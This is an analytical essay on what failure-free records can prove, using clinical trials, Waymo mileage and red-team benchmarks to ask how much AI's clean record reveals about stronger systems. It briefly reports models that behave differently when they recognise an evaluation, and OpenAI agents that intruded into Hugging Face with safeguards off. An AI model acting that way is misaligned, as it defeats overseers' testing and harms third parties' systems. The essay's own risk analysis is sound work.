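# What zero failures can show when hazard depends on capability

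## Hazard, exposure and the range of conditions observed

A zero-event bound is an upper limit on how often an event happens, calculated from trials or operating time in which it never happened. Medical researchers use such bounds when a new drug has harmed nobody in a trial, and the best-known one, the rule of three, requires only one division. The bound applies only to the conditions of the trials. Extending it to other conditions requires a further assumption, such as that the event is no more likely under them, which the trials cannot justify.

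This problem is acute for artificial intelligence (AI). No AI system has so far caused a catastrophe. But the systems in that record were weaker than the ones developers are now building, and much of the worry about AI concerns what stronger systems could do. What can we infer about stronger systems from the record of weaker ones?

### The event and the record

A catastrophe here is an event in which an AI system causes mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. Harm to individual users does not count, even when it is fatal. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), for example, mentions people whom AI systems persuaded to follow wrong and fatal medical advice. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or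 stop an autonomous AI system. If humans regain control after a few days, the loss is not lasting and does not by itself count as a catastrophe.

Other writers define catastrophe more narrowly. The economist Li Gan counts only an irreversible loss of human control in his model of AI development (Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, speaks of an AI takeover, in which AI systems are in charge as humans are today and nobody can stop them (Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). An engineered pandemic that killed millions but left governments in place would be a catastrophe under the wider definition but not under either of these. The probability of a narrower event therefore can't be used as the probability of catastrophe in the wider sense.

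As of early December 2026, the count is still zero. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Even the most alarmed people in the field speak of such a disaster as a future event. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano on a "reasonable chance" of a disaster that kills very large numbers of people within six months, and adds that most of those who share his fears expect such dangers in a few years rather than a few months. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, though "so far" in cyberspace, as Hindustan Times reported. The UN panel also warned of future harm, concluding in July that no one can currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, as Shein (2026) reported in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic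 Harm’*.

In the same month, a communications failure grounded flights across the United States, and for a few hours it looked like a possible serious AI accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ruled out its new AI system, SMART, as the cause that day (Ryan (2026), *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). The head of the FAA later told Congress that a contractor's technician had flooded the network with signals by forcing through the installation of a router on a faulty fibre line (Texas Public Radio (2026), *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). Cancelled flights are far less serious than mass deaths, but the episode shows that a count of zero depends on the rule for deciding which failures AI caused. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) relays Guardian reporting in which experts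 blamed that month's string of outages partly on old infrastructure and partly on the rapid pace of AI-driven software patching. If an outage with such mixed causes killed thousands, people would disagree about whether an AI system had caused it.

### Exposure

Exposure is the number of trials, or the amount of operating time, in which the event could have happened and somebody would have noticed it. For example, running a model on an isolated machine for years adds no exposure to a catastrophe that would require it to break into other computers.

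It is harder to settle whether anyone would notice a failure. Hindustan Times points out that loss of control can build up gradually, as a system's performance drifts silently and human monitoring weakens. An observer who records those months as free of failures is mistaken. Even abrupt failures can be detected late. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July 2026, six days after its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had ended.

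Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed before its stock market flotation that some models behaved differently when they appeared to recognise an evaluation. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* concludes that researchers can then learn less from a clean test result about behaviour after release. An hour of testing that a model recognises as a test is exposure to test conditions, and may count for little as exposure to the conditions of ordinary use.

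An analyst also has to choose a unit of exposure, such as conversations, hours of work by AI agents, or months since a model's release. There is no obvious rate for converting one into another. A billion short conversations may contain fewer opportunities for a takeover than a single month in which agents run a company's servers without supervision.

### Hazard rate, cumulative hazard and survival

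The hazard rate, written h, is the chance per unit of exposure that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over the exposure gives the cumulative hazard, H. The survival probability, S, is the chance of getting through the whole exposure without the event, and it follows from H:

S = e^(−H), so the probability of at least one event is 1 − e^(−H).

Gan gives an example in which the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year. Then H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, the survival probability is e^(−0.12), or about 0.887, and the probability of a catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened earlier. The exponential comes from multiplying the survival probabilities of successive intervals. Twelve monthly factors of 0.99 give 0.886, and the product approaches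 e^(−0.12) as the intervals get shorter.

A probability can also be converted back into a cumulative hazard, H. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI advances at full speed for eighteen months, and the probability of an irreversible loss of control over that period is 75 percent. Gan converts this into a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386. H can exceed 1 because it is a sum of rates, not a probability. Spread evenly over the eighteen months, it is about 0.077 a month, nearly eight times the rate in the small example. The even spread is only for comparison, since in Gan's model, as in most accounts of the danger, the hazard rises as AI grows more capable.

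### What the hazard depends on

If the hazard h is constant, the cumulative hazard H is h multiplied by the exposure time. Every month carries the same risk, so a past month without failures is direct evidence about a future month.

A hazard can also change with time, as when a machine wears out. H is then the area under the curve of h. Suppose the hazard climbs steadily from zero at the start of a year to 0.02 a month at its end. The average is 0.01 a month, so H is again 0.12 and the probability of an event is again about 11 percent. An observer who knew only that no event occurred that year could not tell this process from the constant one. In the second year, the risk is still 11 percent at the constant rate, but if the climb continues to 0.04 a month, H for that year is 0.36 and the risk is about 30 percent.

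For AI, the relevant hazard depends on a covariate, which is a measured condition such as temperature, dose, software version or capability. The function h(x) gives the hazard at the value x. Cox regression, the standard method for estimating how a hazard varies with covariates, uses the covariate values at which events occurred, which is a problem when there have been none. Unlike hazard from wear, this hazard does not change merely because time passes. If AI capability stopped rising tomorrow, h would stay at its present level, and months without failures would again be evidence about the months after them. Capability also has to be measured before it can serve as a covariate, and the measures do not always agree. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index and trails it by three on another, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*.

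Some of the danger may come from gains in capability rather than from the passage of time. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Gan separates state hazard, which accrues for every month that a model of a given capability exists, from step hazard, which accrues for every unit of capability gained, because each advance means training a model whose properties nobody yet knows. Ten years without a failure from today's models would therefore add a great deal of exposure to their state hazard but none to the step hazard of the next advance.

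### The observed range

The observed range is the set of covariate values at which there has been exposure. A claim about a value between observed ones is an interpolation, and a claim about a value outside the range is an extrapolation.

Suppose a lift has made thousands of trips with a load of 200 kilograms and thousands more with 600, all without failure. An engineer who vouches for it at 400 kilograms is interpolating, which requires the mild assumption that a heavier load never makes a lift safer. Under that assumption, the hazard at 400 kilograms is no greater than the hazard at 600, where there were plenty of trips. At 1,200 kilograms, the same assumption implies that the hazard is at least as great as at 600, but it sets no upper limit.

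AI capability resembles the load. In Gan's account, the danger grows with capability because a stronger model is more likely to have unintended aims and more likely to escape its overseers' control. If so, the clean record can put an upper limit on the hazard of models like those already observed, and of weaker ones. Extending the argument to stronger models requires a further assumption that restricts how much the hazard increases, such as a limit on how fast it can grow. The argument then depends largely on the reasons for accepting that assumption.

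There is also little observation at the top of the capability range. By 19 November Mowshowitz had listed Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon as new models, and all had been in use only briefly. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some unreleased models are said to be far more capable than anything available to the public. Faster progress would reduce observation at the top further, because each level of capability would be the newest for less time. The evidence that progress is speeding up is mixed. Mother Jones reported that the research group METR concluded in November that AI development at Anthropic, judged by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, while OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar metric for its own models.

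Hazard depends on safeguards as well as capability. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that every high-profile incident so far involved models in training, in settings that developers had designed to test their limits. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had deliberately switched off standard safeguards. The essay finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and it objects that alarmed commentators have extrapolated from the test episodes far beyond the contexts in which they occurred. This is a sound point about the observed range, because a model can lie inside the range for capability but outside it for safeguards, and bad behaviour without safeguards does not establish the hazard with them. The same reasoning limits how much reassurance released models can offer, since their good record comes from a particular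 combination of capability and safeguards. In July, the United Nations (2026) announced the UN panel's warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. If the panel is right, future systems will fall outside the observed range for both capability and safeguards.

### Confidence bounds and credible bounds

An upper bound "at 95 percent" can mean two different things. For a confidence bound, the percentage describes the long-run success rate of the procedure used to calculate it. If many investigators each collected a record of the same length from a process with the same fixed hazard, and calculated a bound in the same way, at least 95 percent of their bounds would lie at or above the true hazard. Only a Bayesian credible bound means that the hazard has a 95 percent chance of lying below the particular figure obtained. To calculate one, the analyst must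 choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of the hazard before seeing the record, and update it on the record. Analysts with different reasonable priors usually reach similar bounds when there are many failures, but the choice of prior can change the bound considerably when there are none. Christiano says of the probability of a takeover that "any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion", because he knows of no quantitative model or reference class for it (Christiano and Wiblin). A prior for the hazard of a system unlike any before it has the same weakness. Neither kind of bound can make up for a lack of exposure. At an untested covariate value, there are no trials from which to calculate a confidence bound, and the Bayesian update leaves the prior unchanged unless the analyst has assumed a link to the values that were tested.

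### Precursors, pooling and the cases

A precursor is a lesser event that could have developed into the catastrophe but did not. People disagree about whether the AI incidents of 2026 qualify. Pooling means adding up exposure from different versions, settings or model generations as if they all had the same hazard rate.

Surgery and drug trials are the simplest setting for zero-event bounds. Pooling becomes a problem with self-driving cars because the software changes as the miles add up. For the Challenger launch, refrigerator compressors and nuclear reactors, engineers had to judge conditions or accidents beyond their data, and they relied on temperature trends, accelerated tests and precursors, respectively. The same methods and gaps appear for AI in Anthropic's risk reports, the rival measures of capability, the incidents of 2026 and the hazard models of AI development.

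## Surgery and drug trials: bounds from zero events

Doctors had to interpret records with no failures long before AI developers did. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand wrote about the problem in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of their examples, about the contrast agents that radiologists give patients before a scan. The agent in long use causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients who received it had a reaction.

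The absence of reactions in 167 patients is weak evidence that the new agent is safer than the old one, which causes reactions in 0.15 percent of patients. If the two were equally dangerous, there would still be a 78 percent chance of seeing no reactions (0.9985^167). Hanley and Lippman-Hand's rule of three divides 3 by the number of patients to get an upper bound on the risk. Here the bound is 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk. Lowering the bound to 0.15 percent would take 2,000 patients without a reaction.

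Twelve years later, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated the lesson for surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. These surgeons worried most about injuries to a major blood vessel that led to the loss of a limb or death. Eypasch and colleagues collected well-known published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which reported such an injury, and applied the rule to each. The upper bounds ran from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, which correspond to series of roughly 750 and 25 patients. They called it premature or even irresponsible to declare the keyhole method the best one on the strength of a single series. They also warned against taking a small series' high upper bound as a sign that its patients were in more danger, since the bound is high because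 the series contains little information.

### Deriving the rule of three

Let p be the probability of the event in one trial. A single trial passes without the event with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean record becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

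(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The equation then becomes np ≈ 2.996, and rounding gives

p ≈ 3/n

Solving the first equation without the approximation gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Only the 0.05 changes with the confidence level. In the approximate bound, the multiplier is −ln 0.025, or 3.69, at 97.5 percent confidence and −ln 0.01, or 4.61, at 99 percent.

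| Clean trials | 95%: exact | 95%: 3/n | 97.5%: exact | 97.5%: 3.69/n | 99%: exact | 99%: 4.61/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 46.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 11.6% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 15.4% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 3.62% | 3.69% | 4.50% | 4.61% |
| 1,500 | 0.200% | 0.2% | 0.246% | 0.246% | 0.307% | 0.307% |

The rule of three gives a slightly high bound, but by 30 trials the error hardly matters. Whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided matters more, and the label "95 percent" can hide the difference. The rule of three is one-sided, with all 5 percent of the error above the bound. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, uses the upper end of a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5 percent above it and so needs a larger multiplier. Ruling out a risk of 1 percent takes about 300 cases without an event by the rule of three and about 370 by the two-sided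 convention. Bland also explains that the textbook formula for a confidence interval is useless here because it estimates the standard error from the observed frequency, which makes the standard error zero when there are no events.

Researchers can also run the calculation in reverse to choose a trial's sample size. *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin*, a trial of a bronchitis treatment, used an expected reaction rate of 6 percent to calculate a sample of 48.4 patients. At that rate, a sample of this size has a 95 percent chance of including at least one reaction.

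For records measured in time, such as patient-years, the survival formula gives the probability of no event during an exposure T as e^(−hT), where h is a constant hazard rate. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on h of about 3/T. If 1,000 patients each take a drug for six months without a reaction, T is 500 patient-years and the upper bound is 0.6 percent a year. The product hT is the cumulative hazard H, so a record with no events gives an upper bound of about 3 on H over the period it covers, whatever its length. A longer record lowers only the bound on the rate.

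*Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety analysts, calls for the binomial distribution when the denominator is patients and the Poisson distribution when it is patient-years. The binomial models the number of events in a fixed number of trials, and the Poisson models the number of events over time. A total of 500 patient-years can mean 500 people treated for one year or 50 people treated for ten. The two groups are equivalent only if the hazard stays constant over the years of treatment.

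### Bayesian bounds and the choice of prior

The rule of three gives a confidence bound, whereas a credible bound requires a prior. Hanley (2026) concedes in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print* that users still commonly misread confidence intervals after nearly a century of teaching.

The oldest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trial. Agresti traces it to Bayes and Laplace in a history of Bayesian methods for such data. After y events in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of an event in the next trial as (y + 1)/(n + 2). With no events this is 1/(n + 2), as if two imaginary patients had been added to the record and one of them had reacted. For the new contrast agent it is 1/169, or 0.59 percent, about four times the old agent's risk. The 95 percent credible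 bound is about 3/(n + 1), or 1.8 percent. This is almost exactly the rule of three, so anyone who holds a uniform prior can read the confidence bound as a credible bound with little error.

Under the uniform prior, the next m trials after n clean ones are all clean with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A second series as long as the first therefore has about an even chance of containing at least one event. The rule of three's upper limit of 3 applies to the average number of events to expect in that second series, and the actual number varies around that average. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) corrects some writers who took 3 as a reasonable upper limit for the actual number. With the same prior, the chance of three or fewer events is just under 94 percent, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for the count.

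Agresti reports that R. A. Fisher objected to uniform priors in 1956 because priors that are uniform on different scales lead to different results. A prior that is uniform in the risk p gives a 90 percent chance that p exceeds one in ten. A prior that is uniform in the logarithm of p, from one in a million up to 1, gives a chance of about 17 percent. Both priors express ignorance, and nothing in the record determines which scale is right.

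The disagreement matters in practice when there are no events. Analysts usually choose a prior from the beta family, Beta(a, b), because it is simple to update. After n trials without an event, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n), whose mean is a/(a + b + n). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). The Jeffreys prior, which the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys designed to give the same answer on any scale, is Beta(½, ½), which concentrates probability near 0 and 1. For the contrast agent, the Jeffreys prior gives a mean risk of 0.30 percent and a 95 percent bound of about 1.1 percent, while the uniform prior gives 0.59 and 1.8 percent. Winkler and colleagues show that the bound falls arbitrarily close to zero as a and b shrink together towards zero, although each of these priors is supposed to be neutral. With only ten patients, the possible bounds range from almost zero to 23.8 percent.

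Statisticians have not settled on a single prior. Tuyl and colleagues defend the uniform prior, partly because it is one of only two common choices that reproduce the rule of three. In *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, Kerman (2011) finds that conventional priors pull the results towards the edge or middle of the possible range, most strongly when events are few.

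For a rate per unit of time, the corresponding prior is a gamma distribution. Its shape a acts like a number of earlier events, and its second parameter b acts like the exposure in which they occurred. An exposure T with no events changes Gamma(a, b) to Gamma(a, b + T), which has a mean of a/(b + T). With a = 1 and b close to zero, the 95 percent bound is 3/T, as before. The Jeffreys prior has a = ½, which lowers the bound to 1.92/T. If an analyst starts with a prior equivalent to one event in 500 patient-years and then observes 1,000 patient-years without an event, the mean rate falls from 0.2 percent to 0.067 percent a year.

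None of these priors allows for the possibility that the drug cannot cause the reaction. Jeffreys separated the question of whether an effect exists from the question of how large it is, and *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up* (2023) builds its approach on that distinction. An analyst can do the same by placing some prior weight on a risk of exactly zero. If that weight is 50 percent and the rest is spread uniformly over all values of p, then after 167 clean patients the risk to the next patient falls to about 0.0035 percent. The weight on zero rises to 99.4 percent, which makes the 95 percent bound zero.

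That result looks much stronger than it is because the uniform half of the prior consists mostly of large risks, which 167 patients can easily rule out. If the only alternative to zero risk is the old agent's 0.15 percent, the same record raises the probability of zero risk from 50 percent to just 56 percent. A clean record is good evidence that a drug does not cause frequent harm, but it barely helps distinguish rare harm from none. It is plausible that some AI models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, but an analyst who gives that assumption weight for one model has no reason to give it the same weight for a more capable one.

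### When a cautious bound backfires

Winkler and colleagues recommend using existing knowledge to set the prior instead of searching for a neutral one. For the new contrast agent, they set the prior mean at the old agent's risk of 0.15 percent, with a 95 percent chance that the new risk is below 0.75 percent, five times that figure. After 167 patients without an event, the mean risk is 0.022 percent and the 95 percent bound is 0.11 percent, less than a tenth of what the rule of three gives. Much of this reassurance comes from the prior, which relies on the new agent's resemblance to the old one. The method is sensible where that resemblance is well founded. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, likewise report that reliability engineers often do better by borrowing data from similar equipment than by using a noninformative prior.

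Their second complaint is about the habit of erring on the high side. *The First Positive* (2000), which they wrote for doctors, describes the case of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder was serious and perhaps fatal. It affected about one baby in 250,000, and the test caught nearly every case. No false alarm had yet occurred, and her parents needed to know whether this result was one.

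The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 on the false-positive rate. Using this bound as the actual rate in Bayes' theorem gives Casey a less than 2 percent chance of having the disorder, while using the observed rate of zero makes it certain that she has it. Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts, chose a prior of Beta(1, 999), and obtained a mean false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which gives a chance of 5.3 percent. The upper bound was meant to be cautious, but it understated the danger to Casey by a factor of about three, because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder. They conclude that a decision should use the whole distribution of possible risks, or the average when only the next case matters.

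*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moved low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to ordinary beds without heart monitors, and saw no cardiac arrest or other harm in 100 admissions. According to the paper, combining several rule-of-three bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5 percent level implies. Suppose the hospital tracks ten kinds of complication and sees none of them in those 100 admissions. The rule gives an upper bound of 3 percent for each kind, and these bounds add up to 30 percent. But applying the rule directly to the risk of having any of the ten gives an upper bound of 3 percent.

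### What the bound assumes

The rule of three assumes that p is the same in every trial, that the trials are independent, that every event is detected, and that the decision to stop counting did not depend on the results.

If p varies between patients, the bound holds only for the average. Suppose 1,500 patients have no reaction, so the rule gives an upper bound of 0.2 percent, but 100 of them have weak kidneys and face a risk of 2 percent, while the other 1,400 face none. The average risk is 0.13 percent, which is below the bound, but the risk for patients with weak kidneys is ten times the bound. There would still be a 13 percent chance that none of those 100 had a reaction. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that analysts can apply the rule separately to subgroups, such as an age group. The 100 patients with weak kidneys would then have their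 own upper bound of 3 percent. This works only for groups that the trial included. The section on covariate models covers groups that it did not.

When patients' outcomes are correlated, the effective sample is smaller than the number of patients. Suppose a contaminated batch causes a reaction in everyone who receives it, and nothing else causes one. If the 1,500 patients received 15 batches among them, the trial contains only 15 independent observations, and the upper bound on the chance that a new batch is contaminated is 18 percent.

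Missed events weaken the bound in proportion. If doctors detect only one reaction in ten, the clean record limits detected reactions to 0.2 percent and all reactions to 2 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers faced with a claim of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Drug-safety analysts sometimes allow for under-reporting by multiplying the observed cases by up to ten, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*. Multiplying zero cases still gives zero, so the correction has to be applied to the bound.

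Choosing when to stop can remove the guarantee. Suppose a surgical team has a true complication rate of 4 percent, restarts its count after every complication, and publishes as soon as it reaches 100 operations in a row without one. This takes an average of about 1,460 operations, with 58 complications along the way. The published upper bound is then 3 percent, which is always below the true rate. A journal that prints only the complication-free series from many hospitals produces a similar distortion, even if no surgeon means to mislead.

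A correct bound can mislead people who treat it as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when a side effect is first discovered after a drug is on the market, regulators tell companies to derive the frequency on the label from the rule of three, not from the rate of spontaneous reports. The label may then give a frequency of 1 in 500 for a reaction that never appeared among 1,500 trial patients, even when the true frequency is far lower.

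### Clean red-team benchmarks

AI developers test their models with sets of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, which is called red-teaming. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from July, applies the medical arithmetic to these tests. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a company that tests software security, and describes the mathematics as elementary.

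AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. Kaur then asks how well this result distinguishes a rate of 0.001 from a rate of 0.0005. A model would give no harmful answers on the benchmark 59 percent of the time at the higher rate and 77 percent at the lower. The likelihood ratio, 59 percent divided by 77 percent, is also 0.77. Someone who started with even odds between the two rates would now give the higher one a 44 percent chance of being correct.

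The result is weak mainly because 520 prompts are too few for a harm that occurs once in a thousand answers. The closeness of the two rates is not the only cause, since the ratio would still be 0.59 if the safer model never gave a harmful answer.

The benchmark works well for more common harms. If an unsafe model fails on 1 percent of prompts and a safe one on half as many, 458 prompts without a failure shift the odds tenfold towards safety. The number of prompts needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate, to about 4,600 at one in 1,000 and 460,000 at one in 100,000. Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts, and concludes that harms as rare as one in 100,000 need some other kind of evidence. At a rate of 1 percent, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer, because an unsafe model would probably have failed several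 times. These figures depend on assumed rates, and Kaur acknowledges that published estimates for the leading models are sparse.

Benchmark prompts are often not independent, because many are written from the same template. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly. Developers do not always report enough for either method. In its document on Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a flagged answer, but it had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers cannot work out what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

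Human testers who adapt their attacks to a model's replies can learn far more from each trial. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten. If the team fails to break the model, the odds shift ninefold towards safety, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in a thousand. If the team would also break a safe model 85 percent of the time, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. To estimate the team's success rate against unsafe models, the developer must first test the team on a model known to be dangerous. That estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the test and behaves better because of it.

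The last difficulty Kaur raises is that users do not send models the prompts in the benchmark, and adding more prompts cannot solve this. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the real queries. The real queries were ordinary ones, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble genuine attacks. But a harm can be almost absent from the test prompts and common in use, so without an assumption that links the two, a benchmark with no failures places no upper bound on the rate of harm after release.

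## Self-driving cars: adding up miles across software versions

Developers keep updating a self-driving car's software while the miles add up, whereas the drug in a clinical trial stays the same throughout. Even software that never changed would need a very long record to show that it was safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, calculated how long that record would have to be, using human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

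Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as an independent trial with a constant risk of a death. They asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95 percent confidence, that this risk is no higher than the human rate. The calculation is the rule of three in reverse:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50 percent confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, 64 million miles would be enough, while 99 percent confidence would require 422 million.

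These figures assume that nobody dies. A single death raises the multiplier in the rule of three from 3 to 4.74, so the car would need 435 million miles to support the same claim. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 people would die. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would support the claim that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not hope to drive enough miles to test the death rate before releasing the cars to the public.

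### The largest driverless fleet

Waymo has driven almost exactly RAND's distance, but it drove nearly all of those miles after release. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It opened the service to the general public in October 2020, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. It now has more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

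Waymo's safety comparison does not show how many of its crashes were fatal. According to Clubic, the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, so it combines them with crashes that caused serious injury. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer of these than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a difference that Clubic puts at 55 crashes. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and that Waymo had about three, whoever was at fault. If none of the three were fatal, the 95 percent upper bound on Waymo's rate of fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the human death rate in RAND's calculation. One fatal crash would raise the bound to 1.7, and three would raise it to 2.9. RAND's benchmark is only loosely comparable, because it covers all American roads, while Waymo's analysis leaves out motorways and covers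 cities where, Auto.cz notes, it hardly ever snows.

These miles come from a system whose software and vehicles keep changing. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gave the total at the end of September 2025, so Waymo drove more than half of the 271.3 million miles in the next nine months. In October, Waymo (2026) announced a new version of its Ojai robotaxi. The best independent check, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024, so it includes none of the later versions.

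Waymo's safety record relative to human drivers also varies by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below it in San Francisco, and 4 percent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for other companies, because IIHS found that they publish little or no mileage data and that no national rule requires them to.

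### One record, three versions

Suppose a company's cars drive 50 million miles on software version A, 40 million on version B and 10 million on version C, and nobody dies. Let a, b and c be the death rates of the three versions per million miles. The cumulative hazard over the whole record is 50a + 40b + 10c. As with a single rate, a record without events gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3 on this sum:

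50a + 40b + 10c ≤ 3

The record provides only this inequality. Its implications for version C depend on how the analyst assumes the three rates are related.

If all three versions are equally safe, the inequality becomes 100c ≤ 3, and the bound for C is 3 deaths per 100 million miles. The same bound follows from the weaker premise that each version is no worse than the last, called the no-worse-than assumption. Then a and b are at least as large as c, so replacing them with c cannot increase the left side, and 100c is still at most 3.

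If a later version may be worse by any amount, A and B could have had no risk. Their 90 million miles then don't help to bound C's risk, which leaves 10c ≤ 3, or at most 30 deaths per 100 million miles. This is ten times the bound from pooling all 100 million miles, although the record is the same.

Now suppose that the hazard can only rise from version to version. The bound for C is still 30, because a and b could again be zero. But each version's failure-free miles also count towards earlier versions, which are at least as safe. The bound for A therefore uses all 100 million miles, and the bound for B uses B's 40 million plus C's 10 million.

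| Assumption | Bound for A | Bound for B | Bound for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions equally safe | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each no worse than the last | 6 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Hazard can only rise | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| No assumed relation | 6 | 7.5 | 30 |

*Upper bounds at 95 percent confidence, in deaths per 100 million miles.*

Knowing that the hazard can only rise does not help to bound it for the newest version, just as it did not help for the lift loaded beyond its tested range. If we knew a limit on how steeply the hazard can rise, we could count the earlier miles in part toward C, as the section on covariate models explains.

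Pooling the miles without a good reason can hide a dangerous version. Suppose A and B each cause one death per 200 million miles, and an error in C raises its rate to one per 10 million. The expected number of deaths over the whole record is 0.25 + 0.2 + 1, or 1.45, so there is a 23 percent chance that nobody dies. If nobody does, an analyst who pooled the miles would report an upper bound of 3 deaths per 100 million miles for C, when its true rate is 10.

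Restarting the count after every update avoids this error but is hardly practical. Waymo's fleet added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. At that pace, the company would have to leave its software unchanged for more than 16 months to collect RAND's 275 million miles on a single version. The rule would also discourage companies from fixing known faults, since they would lose their whole safety record with each fix.

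### Conservative Bayesian inference

A company usually has some evidence, but not proof, that a new version is no worse. Conservative Bayesian inference can use such partial evidence. The assessor states a few defensible beliefs instead of choosing a complete prior. The method then finds, among the many priors consistent with those beliefs, the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim after the evidence is included. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, trace the idea to work by Bishop and colleagues in 2011.

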